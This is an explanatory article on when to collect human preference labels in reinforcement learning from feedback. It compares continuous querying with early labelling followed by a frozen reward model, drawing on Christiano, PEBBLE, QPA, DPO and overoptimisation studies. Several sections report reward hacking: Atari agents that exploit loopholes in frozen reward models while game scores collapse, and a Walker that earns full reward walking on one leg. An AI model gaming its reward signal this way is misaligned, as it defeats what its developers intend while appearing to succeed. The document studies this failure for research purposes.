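# When to ask for preferences: continuous querying during training versus early querying followed by reinforcement learning on a reward model

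## How preference labels train a policy, and where timing enters

In preference learning, a labeller picks the better of two pieces of an AI system's behaviour, and training then makes the system more likely to behave in the preferred way. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a good summary or a tidy backflip. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three parts: collecting preferences, training a model to predict them, and optimising the system against that model without letting it change too much from its starting point.

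That description leaves open when the preferences are collected. A developer can gather them all before optimisation starts or keep asking for them throughout training. The consequences of this choice depend on how the training loop uses the labels.

### Policies, queries and labels

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action a system might take next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. The policy was a neural network that turned the robot's observations into movements. The researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, instead of writing a formula for a good backflip. They did this 900 times, in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. Each request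 to compare two clips is a preference query, and each answer is a label. The labeller could also call the clips equally good, or say that they could not be compared, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data.

In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A query shows the labeller one prompt with two replies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed four replies at a time, because a labeller who has already read the prompt can judge extra replies with little added effort. Both teams preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because people gave inconsistent answers when asked for an absolute number.

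The labeller can also be a program. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of preference-based methods, uses simulated labellers that answer from the task's true reward, with deliberate errors or short-sightedness added in some versions. These programs answer at once, and the experimenter can also use the true reward to measure how good the policy really is, which human labels alone do not allow.

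### From labels to scores

Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than any person can give. Ziegler and colleagues trained some of their policies on 5,000 human comparisons, but each policy produced 2 million samples during training. A reward model, a network that can score any behaviour, supplies the missing feedback. It is trained so that its scores agree with the human labels.

The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

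$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B score the same, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores one point more, the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and at two points more it is about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference between two ratings. For a robot, the score of a clip is the sum of the scores of its steps.

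The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The labels therefore cannot determine the scores' absolute level, and practitioners usually rescale the scores to an average of zero. The formula also idealises how people choose. In their simulated labellers, Lee and colleagues multiply the gap by a constant. A very large constant gives a labeller who always picks the higher-scoring clip, and a constant of zero gives one who answers at random. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random however obvious the choice, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

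To fit the reward model, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average over all labels of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chooses A and 1.31 when the labeller chooses B. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case. Over many labels, the scores settle at the values that best predict the labeller's choices.

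### The loop, and the step that can stop

The policy acts and produces clips or replies. The training program picks pairs of these, sends them to the labeller, and fits the reward model to all the labels gathered so far. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the updated policy acts again. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel, while the methods that Lee and colleagues benchmarked alternate between improving the policy and improving the reward model.

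Timing enters at the querying step, because the rest of the loop can run without new labels. If the developer stops asking after the first batch, the policy still acts, the reward model still scores its behaviour, and the algorithm still optimises for higher scores, but the reward model gets no new information about what the labeller prefers. Hopper's first clips show a robot that flails and topples. Labels on those clips can teach the reward model which way of toppling looks more like the start of a flip, but none of them compares two nearly complete flips. Once the policy gets that far, its training relies on scores that the reward model has extrapolated. This is distribution shift, where the policy produces behaviours that the labels do not cover. Optimising too hard for such scores can lead to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

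A chatbot usually starts from a better place. Its first policy already writes sentences, so early labels cover a good part of what the final policy will produce, provided that training does not carry it too far away. Developers enforce that proviso with a penalty. In place of the bare score, the policy maximises

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy as it was at the start. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and so the whole term goes by the name of KL penalty. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. A reply that the policy has made ten times as likely as it originally was costs $2.3\beta$ points; at $\beta = 0.1$, a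 score advantage of less than 0.23 would not pay for the change.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the KL penalty. It preserves some variety in the replies, and it keeps the text coherent, which their labellers were not asked to judge. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. This last reason bears on timing, because the penalty is an alternative to collecting fresh labels, which extend the reward model to wherever the policy has gone. The penalty requires no new labels, but it limits how far the policy can improve, and it makes sense only if the starting point is worth staying near, which Hopper's was not.

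### Training without a reward model

A direct preference method updates the policy from the labels themselves. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades score against the KL penalty has a known form: take the original probability of each reply, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

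$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two replies to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one takes the difference of their scores, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. Putting the expression into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

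$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy now does the reward model's job as well. Its score for a reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely it has made that reply since the start. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is 0.14 and the implied preference is a modest 53%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

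Direct methods also exist for robots. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) scores a clip by how probable the policy makes the action at each step, and trains on a fixed set of labelled clips. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL; Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method that also records which policy produced each clip, and tests a version that keeps asking for labels throughout training.

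So the timing of labels and the use of a reward model are separate choices, and all four combinations exist.

| | With a reward model | Without a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Early labels | Offline variant of Ziegler and colleagues | DPO on a fixed label set, Rafailov and colleagues |
| Continuous labels | Clip comparisons during training, Christiano and colleagues | Online PPL, Cho and colleagues |

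The cells describe ways of running a method, so the same method can belong to more than one cell. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarisers with labels collected throughout training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of DPO that keeps the same loss but samples new pairs from the latest policy in every round and has them labelled.

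After labelling stops, a policy trained with a reward model can keep trying new behaviour and getting scores for it, even if those scores become unreliable. Standard DPO has no separate model to score new replies, so further training only reuses the same pairs.

### Two meanings of "online"

Much of the literature discusses timing under the words "online" and "offline", and authors use them for two different things.

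In the first usage, "offline" and "online" refer to when preference labels are collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF offline when only a pre-collected set of preferences is available, and online when the developer can collect more during training. Ziegler and colleagues use the terms this way, as do Christiano and colleagues, who collect every label at the beginning in their "no online queries" test.

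In the second usage, the words describe which policy produced the behaviour used for training. *Humanline* (2025) describes online on-policy training as sampling from the current policy and attaching feedback to the samples, and that feedback may come from a learned reward model or an automatic checker. *BPO* (2024) counts a method as online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, and reserves "on-policy" for methods that always sample from the current version. Kim and colleagues add that methods that gather data in batches between updates are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

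The offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues are offline by the first meaning, because all the human labels concern text from the original model. They are also online by the second meaning, because the policy generates new text throughout and the reward model scores it. It is safer to speak of "fresh labels", meaning new answers from the original labeller, and "on-policy samples", meaning behaviour from the current policy, whoever or whatever scores it.

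*Humanline* reports broad agreement that online training can ultimately perform better than offline training, but requires more computation and is less stable. That agreement is about on-policy samples, which a developer could obtain without collecting new labels, so it does not by itself settle whether to keep collecting labels during training.

The claim to be tested, from Cho and colleagues, is that collecting preference queries throughout training "ensures sustained policy improvement over time". Methods that ask mostly early, and then optimise the policy against a learned reward, supposedly lack that assurance. This comparison is between the bottom right and top left cells of the table, which differ in both the schedule of labels and the presence of a reward model, so a difference in results could come from either.

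## How a label budget is spread over training, and which comparisons are asked

The best-known robot-learning methods use a reward model and collect labels during at least part of training, so few of them query only at the start. A "mostly early" schedule can mean that the query rate falls but never reaches zero, or that it stays constant until querying stops, long before training ends. Developers also have to choose which clips to ask about, and a label collected late in training can be about a clip from much earlier.

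### A rate that falls but never reaches zero

Christiano and colleagues begin with a batch of comparisons between clips from a randomly initialised policy. On the simulated robots, this batch takes 25% of the label budget. With a budget of 700 labels, that is 175, the same number used in the example command for RL-Teacher, OpenAI's published code for training agents from human feedback. On Atari games, the batch is 500 of 5,500 labels, or 9%, and the reward model trains on them for 200 passes before reinforcement learning begins. Without those passes, the policy might learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model and never recover.

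After the first batch, labels arrive more and more slowly. If $t$ is the number of timesteps so far, the rate is proportional to

$$\frac{a}{t + a}$$

with $a$ equal to 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. When $t$ reaches $a$, labels arrive half as fast as they did at the start, and at $2a$ a third as fast. The large first batch gives the policy a usable reward model from the outset, while the later labels adapt that model to situations the policy has only just reached.

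Adding up the labeling rate over time shows that most labels arrive early. By time $t$ in a run of length $T$, the share of labels after the initial batch that have arrived is $\ln(1 + t/a) / \ln(1 + T/a)$. The Atari runs lasted 50 million timesteps. If $t$ is also counted in timesteps, $\ln 6 / \ln 11$, or about 75%, of the 5,000 labels after the initial batch arrive in the first half of the run. Including the initial batch, 77% of the whole budget has arrived by then. A little under 200 labels arrive in the last tenth of the run.

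On Atari, late labels have a disproportionate effect because the reward model trains only on the latest 3,000. This limit gives new labels enough influence when the policy's behaviour has changed. By the end of a run, the model no longer trains on the first 2,500 labels, which include the initial batch and everything from roughly the first 15% of training.

Human labellers follow the schedule only approximately. The contractors worked at uneven rates, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this sometimes concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. On Hopper, one contractor's departure from the usual schedule made the robot's progress irregular.

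The size of the first batch of comparisons and the schedule for later ones are separate decisions. The open-source library `imitation`, which trains reward models from comparisons, has a setting for each.

### A steady rate that stops

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, introduced a method of the same name that asks no questions at first. Because labels on an untrained robot's first clips convey so little, PEBBLE lets the policy explore for 10,000 timesteps before the first query. During this time the policy earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

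$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the state $s$ among the states in memory. A robot that lies still earns little, because its memory is full of nearly identical states, while a new posture earns more. This reward is meant to give the labeller varied clips to compare, and it does not depend on the task.

PEBBLE then collects labels in sessions. After each session's batch of queries, the reward model is trained on all the labels so far. On the walking and running tasks, a session takes place every 20,000 timesteps, or about 20 episodes. For Walker, a two-legged robot, and Cheetah, a running one, Lee and colleagues divided budgets of 1,400, 700 and 400 labels into sessions of 140, 70 and 40. Each budget therefore lasted ten sessions, and the queries ended near step 200,000. For the four-legged Quadruped, they halved the number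 of labels per session, which doubled the number of sessions and moved the end of the queries to about step 400,000.

Four of the robot-arm tasks used sessions of 64 labels every 2,400 timesteps, whatever the budget. A budget of 2,500 labels therefore runs out near step 94,000, and one of 10,000 near step 375,000. Because a larger budget also extends labeling later into training, a better result could come from the extra labels or from their later timing.

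PEBBLE queries at an even rate during the querying period, so its labels are early only relative to the length of the run. On Walker, all the labels fall in the first fifth of a million-step run, or the first two fifths of a 500,000-step run. If the run ended at step 200,000, the same settings would collect labels continuously.

PEBBLE also lets a new label correct what the policy learns from old behaviour, including behaviour from before the first labelling session. Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement-learning algorithms that learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it, partly because such algorithms cope well with a reward that changes during training. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which keeps past behaviour in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The scores stored with that behaviour go out of date when the reward model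 changes, so PEBBLE rescores the entire buffer after each change.

Lee and colleagues tested the two additions on Quadruped with 1,400 labels. Rescoring the buffer improved performance considerably, and exploring before the first query sped up learning and improved the final result. Exploration also helped their version of Christiano and colleagues' method on Quadruped and Walker. Early labels are therefore weak partly because the behaviour they cover is dull, and a developer can improve that behaviour without moving any labels later.

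With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. The version of Christiano and colleagues' method fell short of its own true-reward baseline even with up to 2,100 labels. This comparison is weak evidence about schedules, because the two methods also differ in learning algorithm, use of exploration and choice of queries.

### Moving labels earlier or later

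A fairer comparison keeps the method fixed and changes only when the labels are collected. Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 labels over ten sessions, at times $0, 0.1T, 0.2T, \dots, 0.9T$. An even schedule collects 50% of the labels in the first five sessions. A decreasing schedule, with session sizes proportional to $T/(T+t)$, has weights that fall from 1 to 0.53 and sum to 7.19. The first five weights sum to 4.23, so those sessions collect 59% of the labels. An increasing schedule, with sizes proportional to $(T+t)/T$, has weights that rise from 1 to 1.9 and sum to 14.5. The first five sum to 6, which is 41% of the labels.

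| Schedule | First session | Last session | Labels in the first half | Labels from 30% of the run onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 139 | 73 | 588 | 618 |
| Even | 100 | 100 | 500 | 700 |
| Increasing | 69 | 131 | 414 | 772 |
| Even, but all ten sessions in the first 30% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

The first three rows are much more similar to each other than to the last. Switching from the increasing to the decreasing schedule moves 174 labels from the second half of the run to the first. Ending the sessions at 30% of training leaves the remaining 70% with no labels.

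In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared schedules that decrease the number of queries over time, keep it even or increase it. They used PEBBLE with a simulated labeller that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and ran each schedule ten times. Their benchmark has two walking tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and two robot-arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole). In most environments they found no big gain from the increasing or decreasing schedule, and they judged both less effective than the even one.

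Their schedules were somewhat steeper than those in the table. The decreasing schedule doubled the first session, and the increasing one halved it. If the curves otherwise keep the same shape, about 67% of the labels fall in the first half under the decreasing schedule and about 36% under the increasing one. The finding therefore covers a fairly wide range of schedules, and a developer who plans to ask throughout training can probably use equal sessions without losing much.

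The comparison between schedules does not show what happens if the questions stop. Even the steep decreasing schedule leaves a third of the labels for the second half of training, which may be enough to correct the reward model as the policy changes. If late labels have strongly diminishing returns, the first hundred could matter a great deal and the next two hundred hardly at all. The schedules would then perform similarly, even though removing every late label would do serious harm. Christiano and colleagues tested this more directly with a run that had all its labels at the start, which performed badly.

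The setting also makes early labels look good, because exploration gives the first session varied clips and the simulated labeller never makes a mistake. PEBBLE draws its queries from stored behaviour, so a label moved to a later session may still concern earlier behaviour, depending on the rule that picks the clips.

### Asking where the reward model is uncertain

The simplest rule is to pick pairs of clips at random. This requires no extra computation, but it may use labels on pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly.

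Disagreement sampling is meant to avoid this waste. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They draw ten candidate pairs of clips for every query they plan to ask, have each model predict the labeller's choice, and keep the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the labeller will prefer clip A, either answer will show that at least one model was badly wrong. If all three predict 90%, the answer will probably change the models little.

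PEBBLE normally uses a related rule, entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50-50. The two rules can select different pairs. For example, when all three models give clip A a 50% chance of being preferred, entropy is at its maximum but disagreement is zero. The clips may be equally good, and if so, another label will not separate them.

These rules have helped on some tasks but not others. Disagreement sampling did worse than random choice on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random choice on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah. With a robot arm, both methods made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but generally helped on harder tasks.

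*B-Pref* repeated the comparison on Quadruped and added a rule that spreads queries over clips that look as different from one another as possible. This rule did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Disagreement and entropy again led to better policies than the other rules, even with a simulated labeller that declares a tie when two clips have nearly the same true reward, although they produced more ties with that labeller than the other rules did. A tie can evidently be useful if the reward model did not already rate the two clips as equally good.

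All these rules are meant to improve the reward model overall, but a policy in training needs accurate scores only for behaviour it might adopt next. This may explain why the gains were so uneven.

### Asking about what the policy does now

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that off-policy methods often waste labels on behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. A replay buffer holds clips from many earlier versions of the policy. The reward models may disagree strongly about clips of a robot falling over early in training. A label would resolve that disagreement but do almost nothing to improve a policy that can now walk.

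The problem is first shown in a small navigation task, where an agent moves across a square from the point (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), with steps of at most 1 in each direction. The simulated labeller prefers clips that stay closer to the goal. The agent gets only eight labels, one per session, on clips of five steps. With random or disagreement sampling, the queries were mostly about places that the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned much faster when the queries were about its recent movements.

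The same pattern appeared in walking and running robots. At each session, Hu and colleagues calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the clips that PEBBLE chose, and found that the probabilities were low. Choosing recent clips instead raised them substantially and produced better policies. Nothing else about PEBBLE changed in this test, so the improvement can be attributed to the choice of clips.

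Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on how wrong the learner can be about the value of its current policy, meaning the total reward it can expect from each state and action, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\text{average error in value} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma} + \alpha$$

The first quantity, $\epsilon$, is the reward model's average error per step over the situations the current policy visits. The second, $\alpha$, is the average error the learner adds when it estimates long-run value from the reward model's scores. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. At the usual value of 0.99, $\epsilon$ is multiplied by up to 100, because per-step errors accumulate over many steps. Errors in situations the policy never visits do not affect the bound.

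This argument is incomplete because the bound concerns the value of what the policy already does, while improvement depends on comparing that with actions it seldom takes. Recent clips vary somewhat because the policies in these experiments choose actions partly at random, but the clips may contain no example of a much better strategy. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuition for their method, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

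The method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- **Near-on-policy selection.** QPA picks its queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. On the walking tasks that is about 10,000 timesteps of behaviour, or half the interval between two Walker sessions. The PEBBLE baseline had a query buffer of 100 trajectories, which reaches back about five sessions. QPA needs only one reward model, since it does not measure disagreement.
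- **Hybrid replay.** Half of each training batch comes from the whole replay buffer and half from the recent trajectories. This makes the value estimates more accurate in the region where the reward model has just received labels. When the label budget runs out, QPA goes back to sampling from the whole buffer.
- **Data augmentation.** QPA cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets out of each labelled pair and gives them all the original label. The snippets are 35 to 45 steps long, and the original clips are 50.

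Hu and colleagues could have taken the first change further by having the current policy produce new clips solely for the labeller, so that every query concerned its exact behaviour. They decided against this because producing the clips would take additional time in the environment, which off-policy learning is supposed to save.

The experiments compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a variant of PEBBLE that also trains on labels predicted by its own reward model. They covered six walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs for each method. A simulated labeller used the true reward to give preferences, and all methods received the same number of labels at the same times. The table gives selected final scores, with standard deviations, beside those of SAC trained on the true reward. The last row shows success rates.

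| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking, 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, walking, 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, walking, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid, standing, 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 ± 86 |
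| Humanoid, standing, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Opening a door, 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task. Its lead over PEBBLE is clearest when labels are scarce. With 60 labels on Walker it scores more than three times as high as PEBBLE, and with 150 it scores about one and a half times as high. On other tasks, such as Quadruped and the door task, scores vary so much between runs that the size of the lead is uncertain. On Humanoid with 5,000 labels, all three methods fail, so asking about recent behaviour cannot make up for a budget that is far too small.

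Hu and colleagues also added the three changes one at a time. Near-on-policy selection helped by itself, but the full result required combining it with hybrid replay. Data augmentation helped on most tasks but not all. Hybrid replay alone helped slightly on some tasks, so a small part of QPA's advantage may come from learning more from recent experience, regardless of what the labels cover.

Performance fell when Hu and colleagues mixed older clips with recent ones by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, even though older clips could include good behaviour that the policy has since abandoned. This is evidence against asking about old behaviour. But a replay buffer contains only what the robot has already done, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels on deliberately new behaviour would help, as they did after PEBBLE's exploration phase.

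QPA also clarifies the difference between PEBBLE and the method of Christiano and colleagues. Their method uses on-policy algorithms, which keep no long history, so its queries concern recent behaviour and this kind of misalignment does not arise. PEBBLE's replay buffer makes much better use of each timestep, but it also lets old clips appear in late query sessions. With an off-policy method, the developer must therefore choose recent clips, as well as keep collecting labels, to keep the reward model up to date with the policy.

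In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the labels run out before training ends. With 100 labels on Walker, for instance, QPA requests ten labels every 20,000 timesteps and uses them up near step 200,000. On the two Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled after the labels stopped. Hu and colleagues then ran tests with a larger budget and labels throughout training. QPA again often learned faster than SAC with the true reward, and it also reached a higher score on the Quadruped running task. They suggest that the learned reward reflects an action's longer-term consequences, which the true reward for a single step does not. Those runs had both more labels and later ones, so either could explain the better result.

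## What happens when the reward model stops receiving labels

On the Quadruped tasks, QPA's progress stalled after its labels ran out. A policy can also get worse at that point, because it keeps changing to raise its score from a reward model that stays the same.

### From early labels to misleading scores

Suppose a chatbot includes a worked example in 1% of its replies at the start of training. The developer collects 1,000 labels, each comparing two replies to the same prompt. The probability that exactly one reply includes a worked example is $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 2%, so about 20 of the labels compare a reply that has a worked example with one that doesn't. The probability that both replies include one is 1 in 10,000, so the 1,000 labels probably contain no such pair.

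If the labeller prefers the worked example in 15 of the 20 pairs, the reward model will score worked examples about 1.1 points higher, since $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 75%. Reinforcement learning then makes them more common. Once half of all replies contain one, about 50 of 100 new pairs would compare a worked example with a plain reply, and another 25 would compare two worked examples. Those 100 labels would hold more information about worked examples than the original 1,000.

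The reward model still scores every reply after the labels stop. The policy needs scores that separate correct examples from wrong ones, but the 20 early labels mostly concern whether to include an example. The scores therefore depend on whatever features happened to be more common in the preferred replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as an illustration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better among the labeled replies, the reward model may keep raising the score as answers grow, even after extra text stops helping.

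Once the labels stop, reinforcement learning turns the reward model's rare errors into common ones, because it makes high-scoring replies more frequent whether or not the score is right. An overrated reply that appears once in 10,000 samples does little harm at first, but each update makes it more likely. Underrated replies disappear, and without new labels nobody finds out that they were good.

Errors of this kind do not always make the policy worse. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then a reply with score $s$ has an expected quality of

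$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of real improvement, so replies with higher scores are still better on average. Quality falls while the score rises only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled replies, as they do in the length example. Gao and colleagues expect that this kind of error causes most of the decline in their experiments.

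A larger early batch reduces the noise but may not fix the extrapolation problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the case where the reward model cannot represent the labeller's preferences exactly. Training then finds the best approximation for the starting policy's replies, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's replies. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's replies would not remove that difference.

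### All the labels at the start

The "no online queries" test by Christiano and colleagues is the most direct experiment on timing, because it changes little else. They trained the reward model only on labels from the beginning of training, for both the simulated robots and the Atari games. A simulated labeller answered the queries, so human error did not affect the results. The robot runs used 700 labels, as many as the full method. The Atari runs used 5,000 labels instead of the full method's 5,500, a difference too small to explain much. They averaged the results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game.

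Performance was poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised this part could behave bizarrely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because a nearly random player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips would give the reward model many lost points to learn from and few won ones.

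Christiano and colleagues present these results as learning curves and describe a failure in only one game, Pong. They name no task on which early labels did as well as the full schedule, but they also don't claim that every task suffered equally. They conclude that feedback should generally be collected during reinforcement learning rather than before it.

The experiment also tests early collection in its weakest form, because the labels were collected on clips from a policy that could barely do anything. PEBBLE's exploration phase would have supplied more varied clips, and a language model starts with fluent replies. The bad result therefore reflects both the end of labeling and the narrow range of behavior the labels covered.

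### A reward model that worked for one policy and failed for another

A later experiment removed the second problem. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with a mixture of expert demonstrations and preference labels. Their full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

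New agents trained on these reward models without further labels did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, even though the reward models had already received labels throughout an entire successful run, which should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

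The labels evidently covered the first agent's mistakes but not all the mistakes another agent could make. When labelling continues, the reward model can be corrected soon after the policy starts to exploit an error, because the labeller then sees clips of the bad behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. With continued labelling, an agent's score sometimes fell while its predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. This happened more often when the labels contained errors.

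This is strong evidence that stopping labels can hurt even after good coverage, since choosing the best run's reward model should have favoured the frozen version. It is also evidence that the harm depends on the task. The three games with large losses are the ones Ibarz and colleagues added because they are hard to explore, and the other six had no comparable collapse.

PEBBLE gives a more visible example of feedback correcting an exploit, although the faulty reward was the benchmark's hand-written formula. Lee and colleagues trained the two-legged Walker on this formula, and it earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. They then labelled 200 comparisons of one-second clips themselves and used these labels to train a Walker that used both legs.

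The comparison shows that people can prefer a natural gait that a formula fails to specify. It is weaker evidence about timing, because Lee and colleagues did not also train a Walker with a reward model frozen after 200 early labels. People might also have preferred two-legged walking in an early batch of clips, if any had shown it. Continued labeling lets people object to one-legged walking when it first appears, without having to foresee it.

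### How far a policy can go on a fixed reward model

Atari scores show that a frozen reward model can fail, but not how soon. Gao and colleagues measured this for language models. They replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They generated pairs of replies and labelled each pair by which reply the gold model scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them. They then used the gold model's score as the true measure of the policies' quality.

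They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the average true score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy scores zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation improves the policy, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines.

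The table uses made-up coefficients to show the shape, with $\alpha = 1$ in both columns. The two policies are almost equal in quality at first, but the second has a slightly lower $\beta$, so it can move much further before its quality falls.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True score, $\beta = 0.5$ | True score, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
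| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The true score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with different coefficients, and peaked at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$. They chose the formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

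More labels raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A model that always predicts 50-50 has a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 labels lowered the loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same labels lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different labels lowered it to 0.655, so collecting new labels helped much more than reusing old ones. All the labels were collected before optimisation began, so these results don't test whether the timing of collection matters.

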